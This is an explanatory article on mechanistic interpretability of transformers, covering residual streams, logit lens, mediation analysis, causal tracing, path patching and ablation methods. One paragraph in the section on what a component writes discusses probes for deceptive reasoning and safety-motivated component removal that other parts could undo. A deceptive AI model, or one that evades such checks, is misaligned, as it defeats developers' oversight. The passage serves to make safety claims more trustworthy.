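# Tracing influence and correction across the layers of deep neural networks

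## The network as a chain of causes

A deep neural network is a mathematical function made of many simpler functions, called layers, each of which works on the output of the layers before it. The people who build a network choose its overall shape, but training sets the numerical weights inside the layers, so the builders do not choose what each layer computes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the layers of a trained network compute. One of their main techniques is to change something inside a running network and observe what happens to the output.

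The results are harder to interpret than they look, because a change in one place passes through every later layer, which may preserve, amplify, cancel or compensate for it. The effect of changing a part therefore depends on everything after it as well as on the part itself. Here, a *component* is any part of a network that a researcher can change on its own, from a whole layer to a single neuron. Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, though some of the ideas began with image classifiers.

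### Layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table, the embedding, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). In the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, each vector has 1,600 entries. The vector then goes through the model's layers (48 in that version), and each layer adds its output to it. Researchers call this running vector the *residual stream*, and each token position has its own.

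A transformer layer has two parts, an attention block and an MLP block. Only the attention block moves information between token positions. It contains several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets. The head averages the value vectors using these weights, and a final matrix converts the average into a vector as wide as the stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, also called the feed-forward block, processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the stream's width. The entries of the vector between the two matrices are the neurons.

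If $x_l$ is the stream on entering layer $l$, $a_l$ the output of that layer's attention block and $m_l$ the output of its MLP block, then

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + a_l + m_l .$$

The same equation holds for $x_l$, for $x_{l-1}$ and so on down to the embedding $x_0$. Substituting each into the next gives, for a network of $L$ layers,

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (a_l + m_l).$$

So the final state is the embedding plus the vector that each component added, which is called that component's *contribution*. We can split each attention output $a_l$ further, because it is a sum with one term per head.

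This view of transformers owes much to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which described the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each component takes its input from the stream through one linear map and adds its output through another, so two layers can interact directly even when many others lie between them. A component's output also stays in the stream unless a later component adds its negative.

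The sum is exact, but it doesn't show how later terms depend on earlier ones. For example, $a_7$ is a function of $x_7$, and so depends on everything that layers 0 to 6 added. Changing an early term therefore changes the later ones too.

Normalisation adds a complication. Before each block takes its input, and again before the final output, a normalisation layer rescales the vector to keep its size in a steady range. In the common variant RMSNorm, this means dividing by the root mean square of the entries,

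$$\sigma(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i x_i^2},$$

where $d$ is the width of the stream, and then multiplying each entry by a learned constant. Because $\sigma$ depends on the whole vector, one very large contribution shrinks the share of all the others. On a single run, though, $\sigma$ is just a number, and with that number held fixed the rest is linear. Most transformers normalise only the copy of the stream that goes into a block. As *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) notes, this makes training easier but lets the stream itself grow without bound, whereas normalising after the addition controls the size and can weaken the training signal.

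Some models from 2026 depart from the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with several parallel streams, mixed by a matrix at every layer. Its final state is still a sum, but each contribution has passed through all the later mixing matrices. Kimi built its 2.8-trillion-parameter model K3 on "Attention Residuals", in which each layer receives its own weighted average of the earlier outputs; *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the formula. The same output can therefore have a large weight in one later layer and a very small weight in another.

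### Logits and the logit lens

A language model's output is a score for every token in its vocabulary, about 50,000 of them in GPT-2. The scores are *logits*, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities for the next token. To get the logits, the model normalises the final state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one vector $w_v$ for each vocabulary token $v$. Since the final state is a sum, each logit is a sum as well:

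$$\text{logit}_v = \sum_{c} \frac{w_v \cdot G c}{\sigma(x_L)},$$

where $c$ runs over the embedding and all the contributions, and $G$ stands for the learned constants in the normalisation. Each term is the amount by which one component pushes token $v$ up or down. Suppose that the prompt asks for the capital of France, and that the logit for "Paris" gets +1 from the embedding, +4 from an attention head and −2 from a late MLP block. The logit is then 3.

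This calculation is usually called direct logit attribution, as in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied it to a 7-billion-parameter model at Google DeepMind. They fixed $\sigma$ at its value from the normal run, which makes the terms add up. They also subtracted the average logit over the vocabulary, because raising all the logits by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities.

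The same readout also works on a partial sum. In a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*, the blogger nostalgebraist took GPT-2's stream after each layer and decoded it as though it were the final state, a method called the *logit lens*. In very early layers the top tokens were sometimes nonsense. In later layers they tended to be rough guesses of the right kind, such as a word of the right part of speech, and then better guesses, often close to the final answer well before the last layer. But when the correct next word was a repeat of the rare word "plasma" from earlier in the text, it reached the top only in the last few layers.

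The lens is not guaranteed to work. The post points out that a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still perform the same computation, which would make the intermediate readings meaningless. Residual connections make this unlikely, since each layer only adds to what is already there, but milder forms of the problem do occur. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose and colleagues found the logit lens unreliable on BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In their example from the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, it gave nothing interpretable before layer 21. They proposed the tuned lens, which adds a small trained correction for each layer so that the reading approximates the model's final prediction.

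Even when a reading is clean, a token that ranks first at layer 10 may be displaced by what later layers add. Later layers may also rely on information that never shows up as a top-ranked token, as *PatchLens* (2026) also warns.

### A causal model with nothing hidden

Researchers can see the whole causal structure of a trained network, whereas researchers in medicine or economics usually have to infer causal structure from incomplete data.

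A *structural causal model* consists of variables and the functions that relate them. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model, and a probability distribution describes how often each setting occurs. The functions determine each of the other variables, called endogenous, from its direct causes. McGrath and colleagues describe a network in these terms. The input text provides the exogenous variables, and the network's arithmetic provides the functions. The endogenous variables are the logits and the activations (the values that the network computes along the way). The diagram of the computation is then also the causal diagram. In an ordinary transformer, the same text always produces the same logits, and any randomness in the choice of the next word comes afterwards. This does not imply that the network has learned a causal model *of the world*, and McGrath and colleagues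 explicitly do not claim that it has.

The notation for an experiment on such a model is the *do-operator*, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The expression $\mathrm{do}(A = a')$ means replacing the function that normally computes $A$ with the constant $a'$, leaving every other function alone and recomputing everything downstream. On the diagram, this removes only the arrows into $A$. Setting an internal value by hand in this way is called an *intervention*.

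A researcher can intervene on a head by setting its output to zero while keeping the prompt the same, so that a difference between prompts can't explain any change in the model's answer. Observation alone doesn't rule this out. Prompts on which the head happens to output almost nothing would differ in many other respects from prompts on which it outputs a lot, and any of these might explain a difference in the model's answers.

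The subject is hard partly because networks are large, but mostly because the numbers they compute don't come with meanings. Missing access is not the problem. A model with 80 layers and a stream 8,192 numbers wide computes about 65 billion stream values over a text of 100,000 tokens. People who build a causal model of a disease choose variables that mean something, such as smoking and blood pressure, whereas a network's variables are whatever training produced.

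Researchers also disagree about which variables to use. Many neurons respond to unrelated things, which makes single neurons hard to use as variables. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of one neuron that responds to both cats and cars. A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap slightly. The individual entries of the residual stream are even less suitable as units because, as Elhage and colleagues observe, rotating the whole stream, and the matrices around it to match, would leave the network's behaviour unchanged. Much current work therefore uses *features*, which are directions or other patterns that seem to correspond to a concept. However, researchers have not settled on a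 definition of a feature, and Bereska and Gavves call the field "pre-paradigmatic" for this reason.

Too much freedom in choosing how to translate activations into meaningful variables is also a problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a result by Sutter and colleagues that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, even a network with random weights will match a causal model chosen in advance.

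### Deleting layers from residual networks

The first experiments of this kind on networks with a residual stream used image classifiers. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted layers from trained classifiers without retraining them. In VGG, an older design in which each layer receives only the previous layer's output, deleting any single layer reduced accuracy to chance. In a residual network with 54 blocks, deleting one block usually had no noticeable effect. The exceptions were the few blocks that shrink the image, where deletion reduced accuracy modestly.

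Their explanation starts from the unrolled equation. The signal can go through each block or skip past it, so a network of $n$ blocks has $2^n$ routes from input to output. Deleting a block from VGG cuts the only route, whereas deleting one from a residual network leaves half of them. If the routes work somewhat independently, performance should fall gradually as more of them are removed, and it did. An intact network with 54 blocks had an error rate of about 6%. The error rate was around 20% with 10 blocks deleted, and performance dropped severely with 20 deleted. Shuffling the order of the blocks also hurt performance in proportion to the amount of shuffling.

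Veit and colleagues then measured which routes matter in training. They compared the gradient, which determines how each weight changes, along routes of different lengths, and found that it shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the route. Nearly all of the gradient came from routes 5 to 17 blocks long, which make up 0.45% of all routes. As a check, they trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step, which keeps the routes short. Its error rate was 5.96%, against 6.10% for normal training, a difference within the noise.

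Treating a residual network as a set of separate routes is exact for gradients, because the chain rule turns the network's derivative into a sum with one term per route. The signal itself is harder to divide this way. Routes that meet at a block cannot be separated cleanly, because the block is nonlinear and its response to the sum of two inputs is generally not the sum of its responses to each.

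Language models tolerate similar treatment. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) skipped layers of Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, reordered them and ran them in parallel, again without retraining. The first and last few layers were essential, but disturbing the middle ones reduced performance gradually. The middle layers do not all do the same job, since replacing them with copies of the centre layer did more harm than leaving them out. Performance fell much more on mathematical word problems than on common-sense questions, which suggests that the order of the layers matters when an answer takes several steps.

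### What a component writes and what depends on it

What a component writes, what would change without it, and what its information is used for are three separate questions. Deleting a layer addresses only the second, so a layer may be doing something even if deleting it changes almost nothing.

In the earlier example, a head adds +4 to the logit for "Paris". We can read that contribution directly from the sum, but we need a second run to find how much the logit would change without the head, and the answer may not be 4. The late MLP block might add its −2 only in response to the head, in which case removing the head removes both contributions and the logit falls by just 2. A later head might also make up part of the loss. We can't tell from either number whether the head's output has another use, such as helping a later head find the right position to attend to.

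The answers to the first two questions differ greatly in practice. McGrath and colleagues measured both quantities for every layer of their model on prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays. They expected removing a layer to do at least as much damage as the direct reading indicated, since removal might also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers it did less, and the two measures were only weakly correlated except in the late layers.

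Showing that a model uses a piece of information takes yet another kind of evidence. A common tool is the *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as the sentiment of a sentence, from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but it may be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may ignore it. To test for use, researchers can erase the direction that the probe found and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues point out that a change is evidence that the model used the information, provided the erasure did not damage anything else. No change proves little, because a second copy of the information or another route may have kept the behaviour going. The components where a behaviour is most visible are also not necessarily those where intervening works best, as Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia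 and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* when they attached trained lenses to attention blocks, MLP blocks and the stream itself.

These distinctions matter most when someone wants to rely on a claim about how a model works. Suppose a developer reports that a probe detects deceptive reasoning, or that removing a certain component makes a model safe. The probe might be responding to something that merely accompanies deception, and Barez and colleagues argue that only targeted interventions can distinguish this from detecting deception itself. In the second case, another part of the model might take over the removed component's work on inputs nobody tested. A report that removing a component had no effect is just as easy to misread, because the component may do nothing or something else may be able to do its work.

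## Direct, indirect and total effects

A component's output can differ from the change that removing the component would cause. The standard terms for this difference come from *causal mediation analysis*, a set of methods for working out how much of a cause's effect passes through intermediate variables. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) gives the example of a birth-control pill that may cause blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself causes clots, so it may have a harmful direct effect and a protective indirect one. A trial that only counts clots measures the total effect.

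For a network, let $Z$ be the component that we change, from its normal value $z$ to an altered value $z'$. The *mediators* $M$ are the later components that can respond to the change. They take the values $m(z)$ in the normal run and $m(z')$ when $Z$ has its altered value. If $Y$ is the output on a fixed prompt, for instance one logit, the three effects are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total} &= Y(z', m(z')) - Y(z, m(z)),\\
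\text{direct} &= Y(z', m(z)) - Y(z, m(z)),\\
\text{indirect} &= Y(z, m(z')) - Y(z, m(z)).
\end{aligned}$$

The total effect of changing $Z$ is the change in the output when every later component can respond. The direct effect is the change in the output when $Z$ changes but the mediators keep their normal values. The indirect effect is the change in the output when $Z$ keeps its normal value but the mediators take the values they would have if $Z$ had changed.

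### Measuring the three effects

*Ablation* and *activation patching* both measure the total effect. Ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, an average or the component's output on an unrelated prompt. Activation patching replaces it with the component's output on a chosen second prompt. The rest of the network then computes from the replacement, and the result depends partly on which replacement the researcher chose.

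The direct effect on a logit often needs no second run. With the normalisation factor $\sigma$ held fixed, replacing $z$ with $z'$ changes the logit of token $v$ by

$$\frac{w_v \cdot G(z' - z)}{\sigma}.$$

If $z'$ is zero, the direct effect is the component's direct logit attribution with the sign reversed. Only a component at the last token position can have a direct effect on the next-token prediction, because information from other positions has to pass through an attention head.

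Measuring the indirect effect takes two further runs. In the first, the researcher alters $Z$ and records the values of all the later components. In the second, the researcher restores $Z$ but sets the later components to the recorded values. The formula in McGrath and colleagues differs slightly because it sets these components to their values from a different prompt. This introduces differences that $Z$ did not cause, so the definition here follows Pearl's.

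For example, suppose an early head P adds 1.0 to a logit, a later head N adds −0.7 times whatever P adds, and nothing else contributes.

| Run | P | N | Logit | Change from normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.0 | −0.7 | 0.3 | |
| P removed, N responds | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 (total) |
| P removed, N held | 0 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −1.0 (direct) |
| P normal, N as if P were gone | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.7 (indirect) |

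P adds 1.0, but removing it causes a drop of only 0.3. These numbers are invented but realistic. In the middle layers of the model that McGrath and colleagues studied, later layers compensated for about 70% of the drop after an ablation, partly through what they called the Hydra effect. The total effect can also be larger than the direct effect. Ablating early layers of the same model had large total effects even though those layers had almost no direct effect, because later layers depend on their output.

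### When the parts do not sum to the total

In the table, the direct and indirect effects sum to the total. For a logit, this always holds if $M$ includes every later component and $\sigma$ stays fixed, because the logit is then a plain sum. The equality can fail if a later computation combines $Z$ and $M$ nonlinearly.

Suppose that a third component, later than both heads, adds 0.2 × P × N, and that we treat it as part of the output calculation instead of as a mediator. Then

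$$Y = P + N + 0.2\,PN,$$

and the normal logit is 1.0 − 0.7 − 0.14 = 0.16. If we remove P and let N respond, the logit falls to 0, a total effect of −0.16. If we remove P and hold N at −0.7, the logit is −0.7, so the direct effect is −0.86. With P normal and N at 0 the logit is 1.0, so the indirect effect is +0.84. These two sum to −0.02. The remaining −0.14 is the *interaction*, the part of the total that appears only when P and N change together. Counting the third component as a mediator makes the sum work again, with a direct effect of −1.0 and an indirect effect of +0.84. The split therefore depends on what the researcher counts as a mediator.

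Pearl proved that, with or without interactions, the total effect of removing P equals the direct effect of removing it minus the indirect effect of putting it back. Here the direct effect of removing P is −0.86, and the indirect effect of putting it back, starting with P absent, is −0.7, so the total effect is −0.86 − (−0.7) = −0.16. In a linear system, reversing a change only reverses the sign of its effect, so the total effect of removing P is the sum of the direct and indirect effects of removing it.

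Another convention, used in the survey *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), defines the indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect. The direct and indirect effects then add up to the total by definition, and the indirect effect in the example becomes +0.70 instead of +0.84. Two papers can therefore correctly report different indirect effects for the same network.

An interaction can make the direct and indirect effects both zero even when the total effect is not. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only if treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug has no direct effect on this patient, because it does nothing when aspirin is held at its untreated level of zero. If aspirin alone does nothing either, the indirect effect is also zero, yet the drug cures the patient. A weak indirect effect therefore does not imply a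 strong direct one, contrary to the reasoning in *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025).

The size of an effect also depends on the output measure. Heimersheim and Nanda note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) that adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Effects that sum exactly in logits therefore usually don't sum in probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to measure the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer, which is nearly linear in the residual stream and ignores components that raise both logits equally. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) also examines interactions that ordinary patching hides.

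### Prompts as causes and components as mediators

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used mediation analysis to study gender bias in GPT-2. They treated a change to the prompt as the cause and the model's components as mediators. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. To measure the indirect effect through a neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave the neuron the value it takes for "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" but held the neuron at its value for "nurse".

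This is rarely possible in medicine, because it requires knowing how the same patient would fare both with and without the treatment. But a researcher can run a network on the same sentence as often as needed.

What the terms mean also depends on what counts as the cause. Activation patching sets a neuron to its value on a second prompt and lets everything later respond. The result is an indirect effect *of the prompt* through that neuron, but the total effect *of the neuron* in the sense defined above. In papers, the "indirect effect" of a head is often this quantity.

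Vig and colleagues studied attention heads using sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. In the smallest standard GPT-2, intervening on 10 heads had as much effect as intervening on all 144. The direct and indirect effects roughly summed to the total effect, which surprised the researchers because the model is so nonlinear. They showed that the effects can add up this way only if the interaction is small.

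The result for neurons was very different. In the same model, the effects of intervening on neurons separately summed to 4.0, but intervening on all of them at once had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons reinforce one another. However, they measured effects as proportional changes in the ratio of two probabilities, and this ratio grows exponentially with the difference between the logits. Many small effects that added up in the logits would multiply in the ratio, so the gap is weaker evidence of interaction inside the network than it appears.

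### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used the same approach to study where a model recalls facts. Its method, *causal tracing*, compares three runs on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researcher stores its activations.
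2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, here "The Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, the noise remains, but the researcher sets the stream at one layer and one token position to its clean value. Everything later computes from there.

The total effect of the noise is the clean probability of "Seattle" minus the corrupted one. The indirect effect through the restored state is the restored probability minus the corrupted one. On 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the stream at the subject's last token recovered up to 8.7 points, at layer 15. Meng and colleagues recovered up to 6.6 points by restoring MLP contributions at that token, compared with 1.6 for attention. Neighbouring layers carry much of the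 same information, so their indirect effects overlap and these figures are not shares of the 18.6 points.

To check the role of the MLP blocks, Meng and colleagues repeated the restorations while freezing that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, but restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. Freezing the attention outputs produced no similar pattern. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject. The freezing test supports this better than the size of the individual effects does, because it shows that the early states act through the MLP blocks. Meng and colleagues also considered measuring the direct effect, the part that bypasses the chosen mediator, but found it noisy and uninformative.

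*Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) applies causal tracing to SpiritLM, a model that handles both speech and text.

### Path patching

The freezing test measured a *path-specific effect*, the effect that travels only along chosen paths. Pearl had defined such effects for causal models in general. In networks, researchers usually measure them with *path patching*. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced this method in *Interpretability in the Wild* while looking for the *circuit*, a small set of components and connections, that leads GPT-2 small to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

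To measure how a head, the sender, affects a later part of the model, the receiver, they made four runs:

1. Run the model on a new prompt in which three unrelated names replace the original ones, and store the activations.
2. Run it on the original prompt, and store those too.
3. Run it on the original prompt again, with the sender set to its value from the new prompt and all other heads frozen at their original values. Recompute the MLP blocks and the normalisation, and record the value that the receiver would take.
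4. Run it on the original prompt once more, with only the receiver set to the recorded value. Recompute everything after it.

When the receiver is the final state of the stream, this gives the sender's effect on the logits, excluding any effect through other heads. The model normally preferred the right name by 3.56 logits on average, and only a few heads in the last layers affected this preference much. Patching three of them lowered it sharply. These heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output, so Wang and colleagues called them *name movers*. Patching two other heads raised the preference, because these *negative name movers* lower the logits of the names they attend to. Wang and colleagues then used the name movers' queries as the receiver and found four earlier heads that steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name, "John".

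Wang and colleagues' "direct effect" includes routes through the MLP blocks, because run 3 recomputes those blocks. In the earlier example, their method gives P a direct effect of −1.0 if N is an attention head, but −0.3 if N is an MLP block, because N's output then changes in run 3.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the stream. Written out in full, its output is

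$$f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x.$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path from input to output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give each appearance its own copy of the input, which amounts to turning the network's diagram into a tree. The paths that a hypothesis calls important receive the normal prompt $x_r$, and the others receive a second prompt $x_c$. To test whether $f_1$ ignores the output of $f_0$, for instance, they compute

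$$f_1(f_0(x_c) + x_r) + f_0(x_r) + x_r.$$

Here the network computes $f_0$ twice, once on $x_c$ for the input to $f_1$ and once on $x_r$ for the direct route to the output. It then recomputes $f_1$ on the mixture. A value that depends only on $x_r$ is the same as in the normal run, so it is effectively frozen. If the output matches the normal one, the hypothesis passes the test.

Suppose that P is zero on the second prompt. Sending that value along P's direct route changes the logit by −1.0, sending it along the route through N changes the logit by +0.7, and sending it along both changes the logit by −0.3. Patching P as a whole gives only the −0.3. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching for this kind of case, where one component affects the output directly and another amplifies or cancels that effect. Ordinary patching cannot distinguish this from a chain in which the first component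 acts only through the second.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues score a hypothesis by its average unexplained effect, which is how much the output changes when the unimportant paths receive the second prompt. They divide this by the change when all paths receive it, and subtract the result from 1 to get the proportion explained. They tested a standard account of *induction heads*, which continue a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. In this account, a head in an earlier layer marks each token with the one before it, and the induction head uses these marks to find the token to copy. In a two-layer model without MLP blocks, the paths in this account explained only 28.2% of the behaviour. Adding routes through other first-layer heads, and letting the model match up to three recent tokens, raised this to 55.2%. One induction head also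 seemed to repeat words that tend to recur, whatever came before them, and including the paths for this raised the figure to 73.5%.

A high score shows that the chosen paths are *sufficient* to reproduce the behaviour on the tested prompts, but other paths may also contribute. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of identical components that decide an output by majority vote. Any majority reproduces the result, so a hypothesis can leave out the rest and still score perfectly. Paths that cancel each other out also count as unimportant. If N wrote −1.0 times P, a hypothesis that ignored both of P's routes would score no worse, although P and N would both be active on every prompt.

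### When a later component erases earlier writing

Direct logit attribution does not account for how later components respond, so it can overstate how much the model's answer depends on a component, as it does for P.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found such a case, which they describe in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*. They studied GELU-4L, a small four-layer language model. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that, because many components share the limited width of the stream, some might do "memory management" by clearing out what earlier ones wrote. To look for this, Janiak and colleagues tracked how much of a head's output $b$ was still present in the stream $a$ at later layers, using the ratio

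$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the output is fully present, and 0 means none of it remains in that direction. For one head in the first layer, the ratio was about 1 until the third layer's attention block, which reduced it to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that block wrote in the opposite direction, together erasing about 91% of the first head's output. To check that these heads were responding to the first head, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from the input that the six heads use to compute their value vectors. The ratio then stayed at 0.91.

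Across 30 text samples, they also compared the first head's direct effect on the logit gap between the top two predictions with the direct effect of the erasing heads' response to that head. The two effects were strongly negatively correlated (−0.70), and on average the response removed about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution. This is lower than the 91% measured for the whole vector because it counts only the effect on the top two tokens.

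Janiak and colleagues then wrote four prompts on which direct logit attribution would be misleading. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and direct logit attribution gives the first-layer head substantial credit for favouring "bottom" over "top". But when they fed that head 300 unrelated texts, its attributed contribution hardly changed. The head pushes towards "bottom" whatever the prompt, so its contribution does not depend on the cupboard sentence. The contributions of other heads with high attributions changed greatly in the same test.

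The example comes from one head in a small model, with prompts that Janiak and colleagues designed to expose the problem, so it does not show how common the problem is. They recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers and using activation patching alongside direct attribution. Averaging helps with a head like this one, because its constant push towards "bottom" favours the right answer on some prompts and the wrong one on others. It would not help with a head like P, which writes the right answer each time and has most of it erased each time. The average direct attribution of such a head is still 1.0, and the researcher has to patch or ablate it to find that its total effect on the model's answer is only 0.3.

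## What to put in place of a removed signal

Ablating head P in the earlier example lowered the logit by 0.3 because the replacement was zero. Suppose the researcher instead uses P's average output across prompts, which adds 0.8. N then adds −0.56, and the logit falls only from 0.30 to 0.24. The measured effect is one fifth as large, even though the network and the prompt are the same. The result also depends on whether the researcher damages a working run or repairs a damaged one, and on how they score the output.

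### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can harm a model's predictions. *Deletion* is the loss of the information about the prompt that the component's output carried. *Spoofing* is the harm the replacement itself does, either by making later layers treat the prompt as a different one or by giving them a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Someone studying how much a component matters usually wants to measure deletion alone.

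Suppose a component outputs 11 when a sentence repeats the first of two names, and 9 when it repeats the second. Each replacement hides which name it was, but with different side effects:

- Zero ablation also removes the constant 10 that later layers may rely on.
- Mean ablation keeps the constant, but 10 is a value that the component never produces.
- Resample ablation uses the component's output on a random prompt. The value is always a normal one, but half the time it points to the wrong name.
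- Optimal ablation, Li and Janson's proposal, uses whichever constant does the least harm.

Formally, if $M(x)$ is the model's normal prediction on prompt $x$ and $M(x; a)$ is its prediction with the component set to $a$, the optimal constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big),$$

where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. No replacement chosen without regard to the prompt can do better on average. The loss from resampling, for instance, is an average of the losses that different fixed values would cause, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member. Since all four methods delete the same information, any damage beyond the optimal figure must come from spoofing.

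Li and Janson compared the methods on every attention head and MLP block of GPT-2 small as it completed the sentence about Mary and John. They also included a replacement taken from a matched prompt, which was the same sentence with other names.

| Replacement | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of damage from this method (median component) | Rank correlation with matched-prompt damage |
|---|---|---|
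| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |
| Matched prompt | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as necessary. It also ranked the components quite differently than the matched prompts did, so rescaling alone wouldn't correct its results.

A small effect when the optimal constant replaces a component's output doesn't show that the component contributes little in a normal run. Later components can respond to the constant, and the optimal one may make them compensate especially well. A replacement taken from a matched prompt has a different limitation. Most of the sentence is unchanged, so the replacement still carries some information about the original prompt.

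The choice of replacement also affects how good a circuit looks, because researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it. With mean, resample or matched-prompt replacement, automated searches found circuits with fewer connections and 84–85% less loss than the one Wang and colleagues found by hand. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. Li and Janson conclude that spoofing had made the hand-built circuit look worse than it was. But part of the improvement may come from the fitting, since a trained constant can supply whatever a missing component normally adds on every prompt of the task.

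The best constant for one component also depends on which others are removed. Li and Janson therefore train the constants together with the circuit, whereas *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, computes each component's constant in advance.

### Noise and matched prompts

Causal tracing corrupts the prompt, not a component, by adding noise to the subject's embeddings. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares this with swapping in a similar subject, such as changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". Both methods then restore components to their values from the original prompt.

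On 145 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL, restoring five neighbouring MLP blocks at the subject's last token gave a clear peak around layer 16 under noise, but the peak hardly stood out with swapped subjects. Noise gave peaks two to five times as high, depending on how many layers were restored together. This makes Meng and colleagues' conclusion that middle MLP blocks retrieve facts less secure, because their freezing test used the same kind of noise. However, swapping gave sharper results than noise on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

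The corruption method also changed which heads Zhang and Nanda detected in the Mary-and-John task. They corrupted the second "John" and scored each restored head by the probability of the right name. Swapping in "Mary" revealed one of the three name movers and three of the four heads that steer them. Adding noise revealed two of the steering heads but no name movers. It also made one first-layer head look harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps by detecting the repeated name.

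Zhang and Nanda examined attention in the corrupted runs for an explanation. On normal prompts, the name movers gave 58% of their attention to "Mary". Swapping the name preserved this pattern but reversed the roles of the two names. Under noise, the name movers gave 26% to "Mary" and 21% to "John". Restoring the four steering heads fully recovered the model's preference after a swap, but only about half of it under noise. The noise had therefore disrupted the mechanism as well as hiding which name was repeated.

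For causal tracing, Li and Janson replaced the subject's embeddings with a trained constant instead of adding noise to them. In GPT-2 XL, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, whereas no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2% under noise. Around layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% under noise. The effect therefore looked more spread out across layers under noise.

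A matched prompt keeps the input normal, but it can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of changing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" to "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can locate components that deal with the politician, but it misses any that establish that the answer is a country, because the answer is a country in both prompts. The results also depend on which word is changed. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the name movers when they corrupted the second "John", but almost every method found all three when they corrupted the first two names.

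### Restoring a clean value or corrupting one

Researchers call the restoring step in causal tracing *denoising*. *Noising* does the reverse, giving one component its corrupted value in a clean run. Denoising tests whether a component's clean value is *sufficient* to bring the behaviour back while the input stays corrupted. Noising tests whether that value is *necessary*, meaning that the behaviour fails without it even when everything else is intact. Ablation in a normal run also tests necessity.

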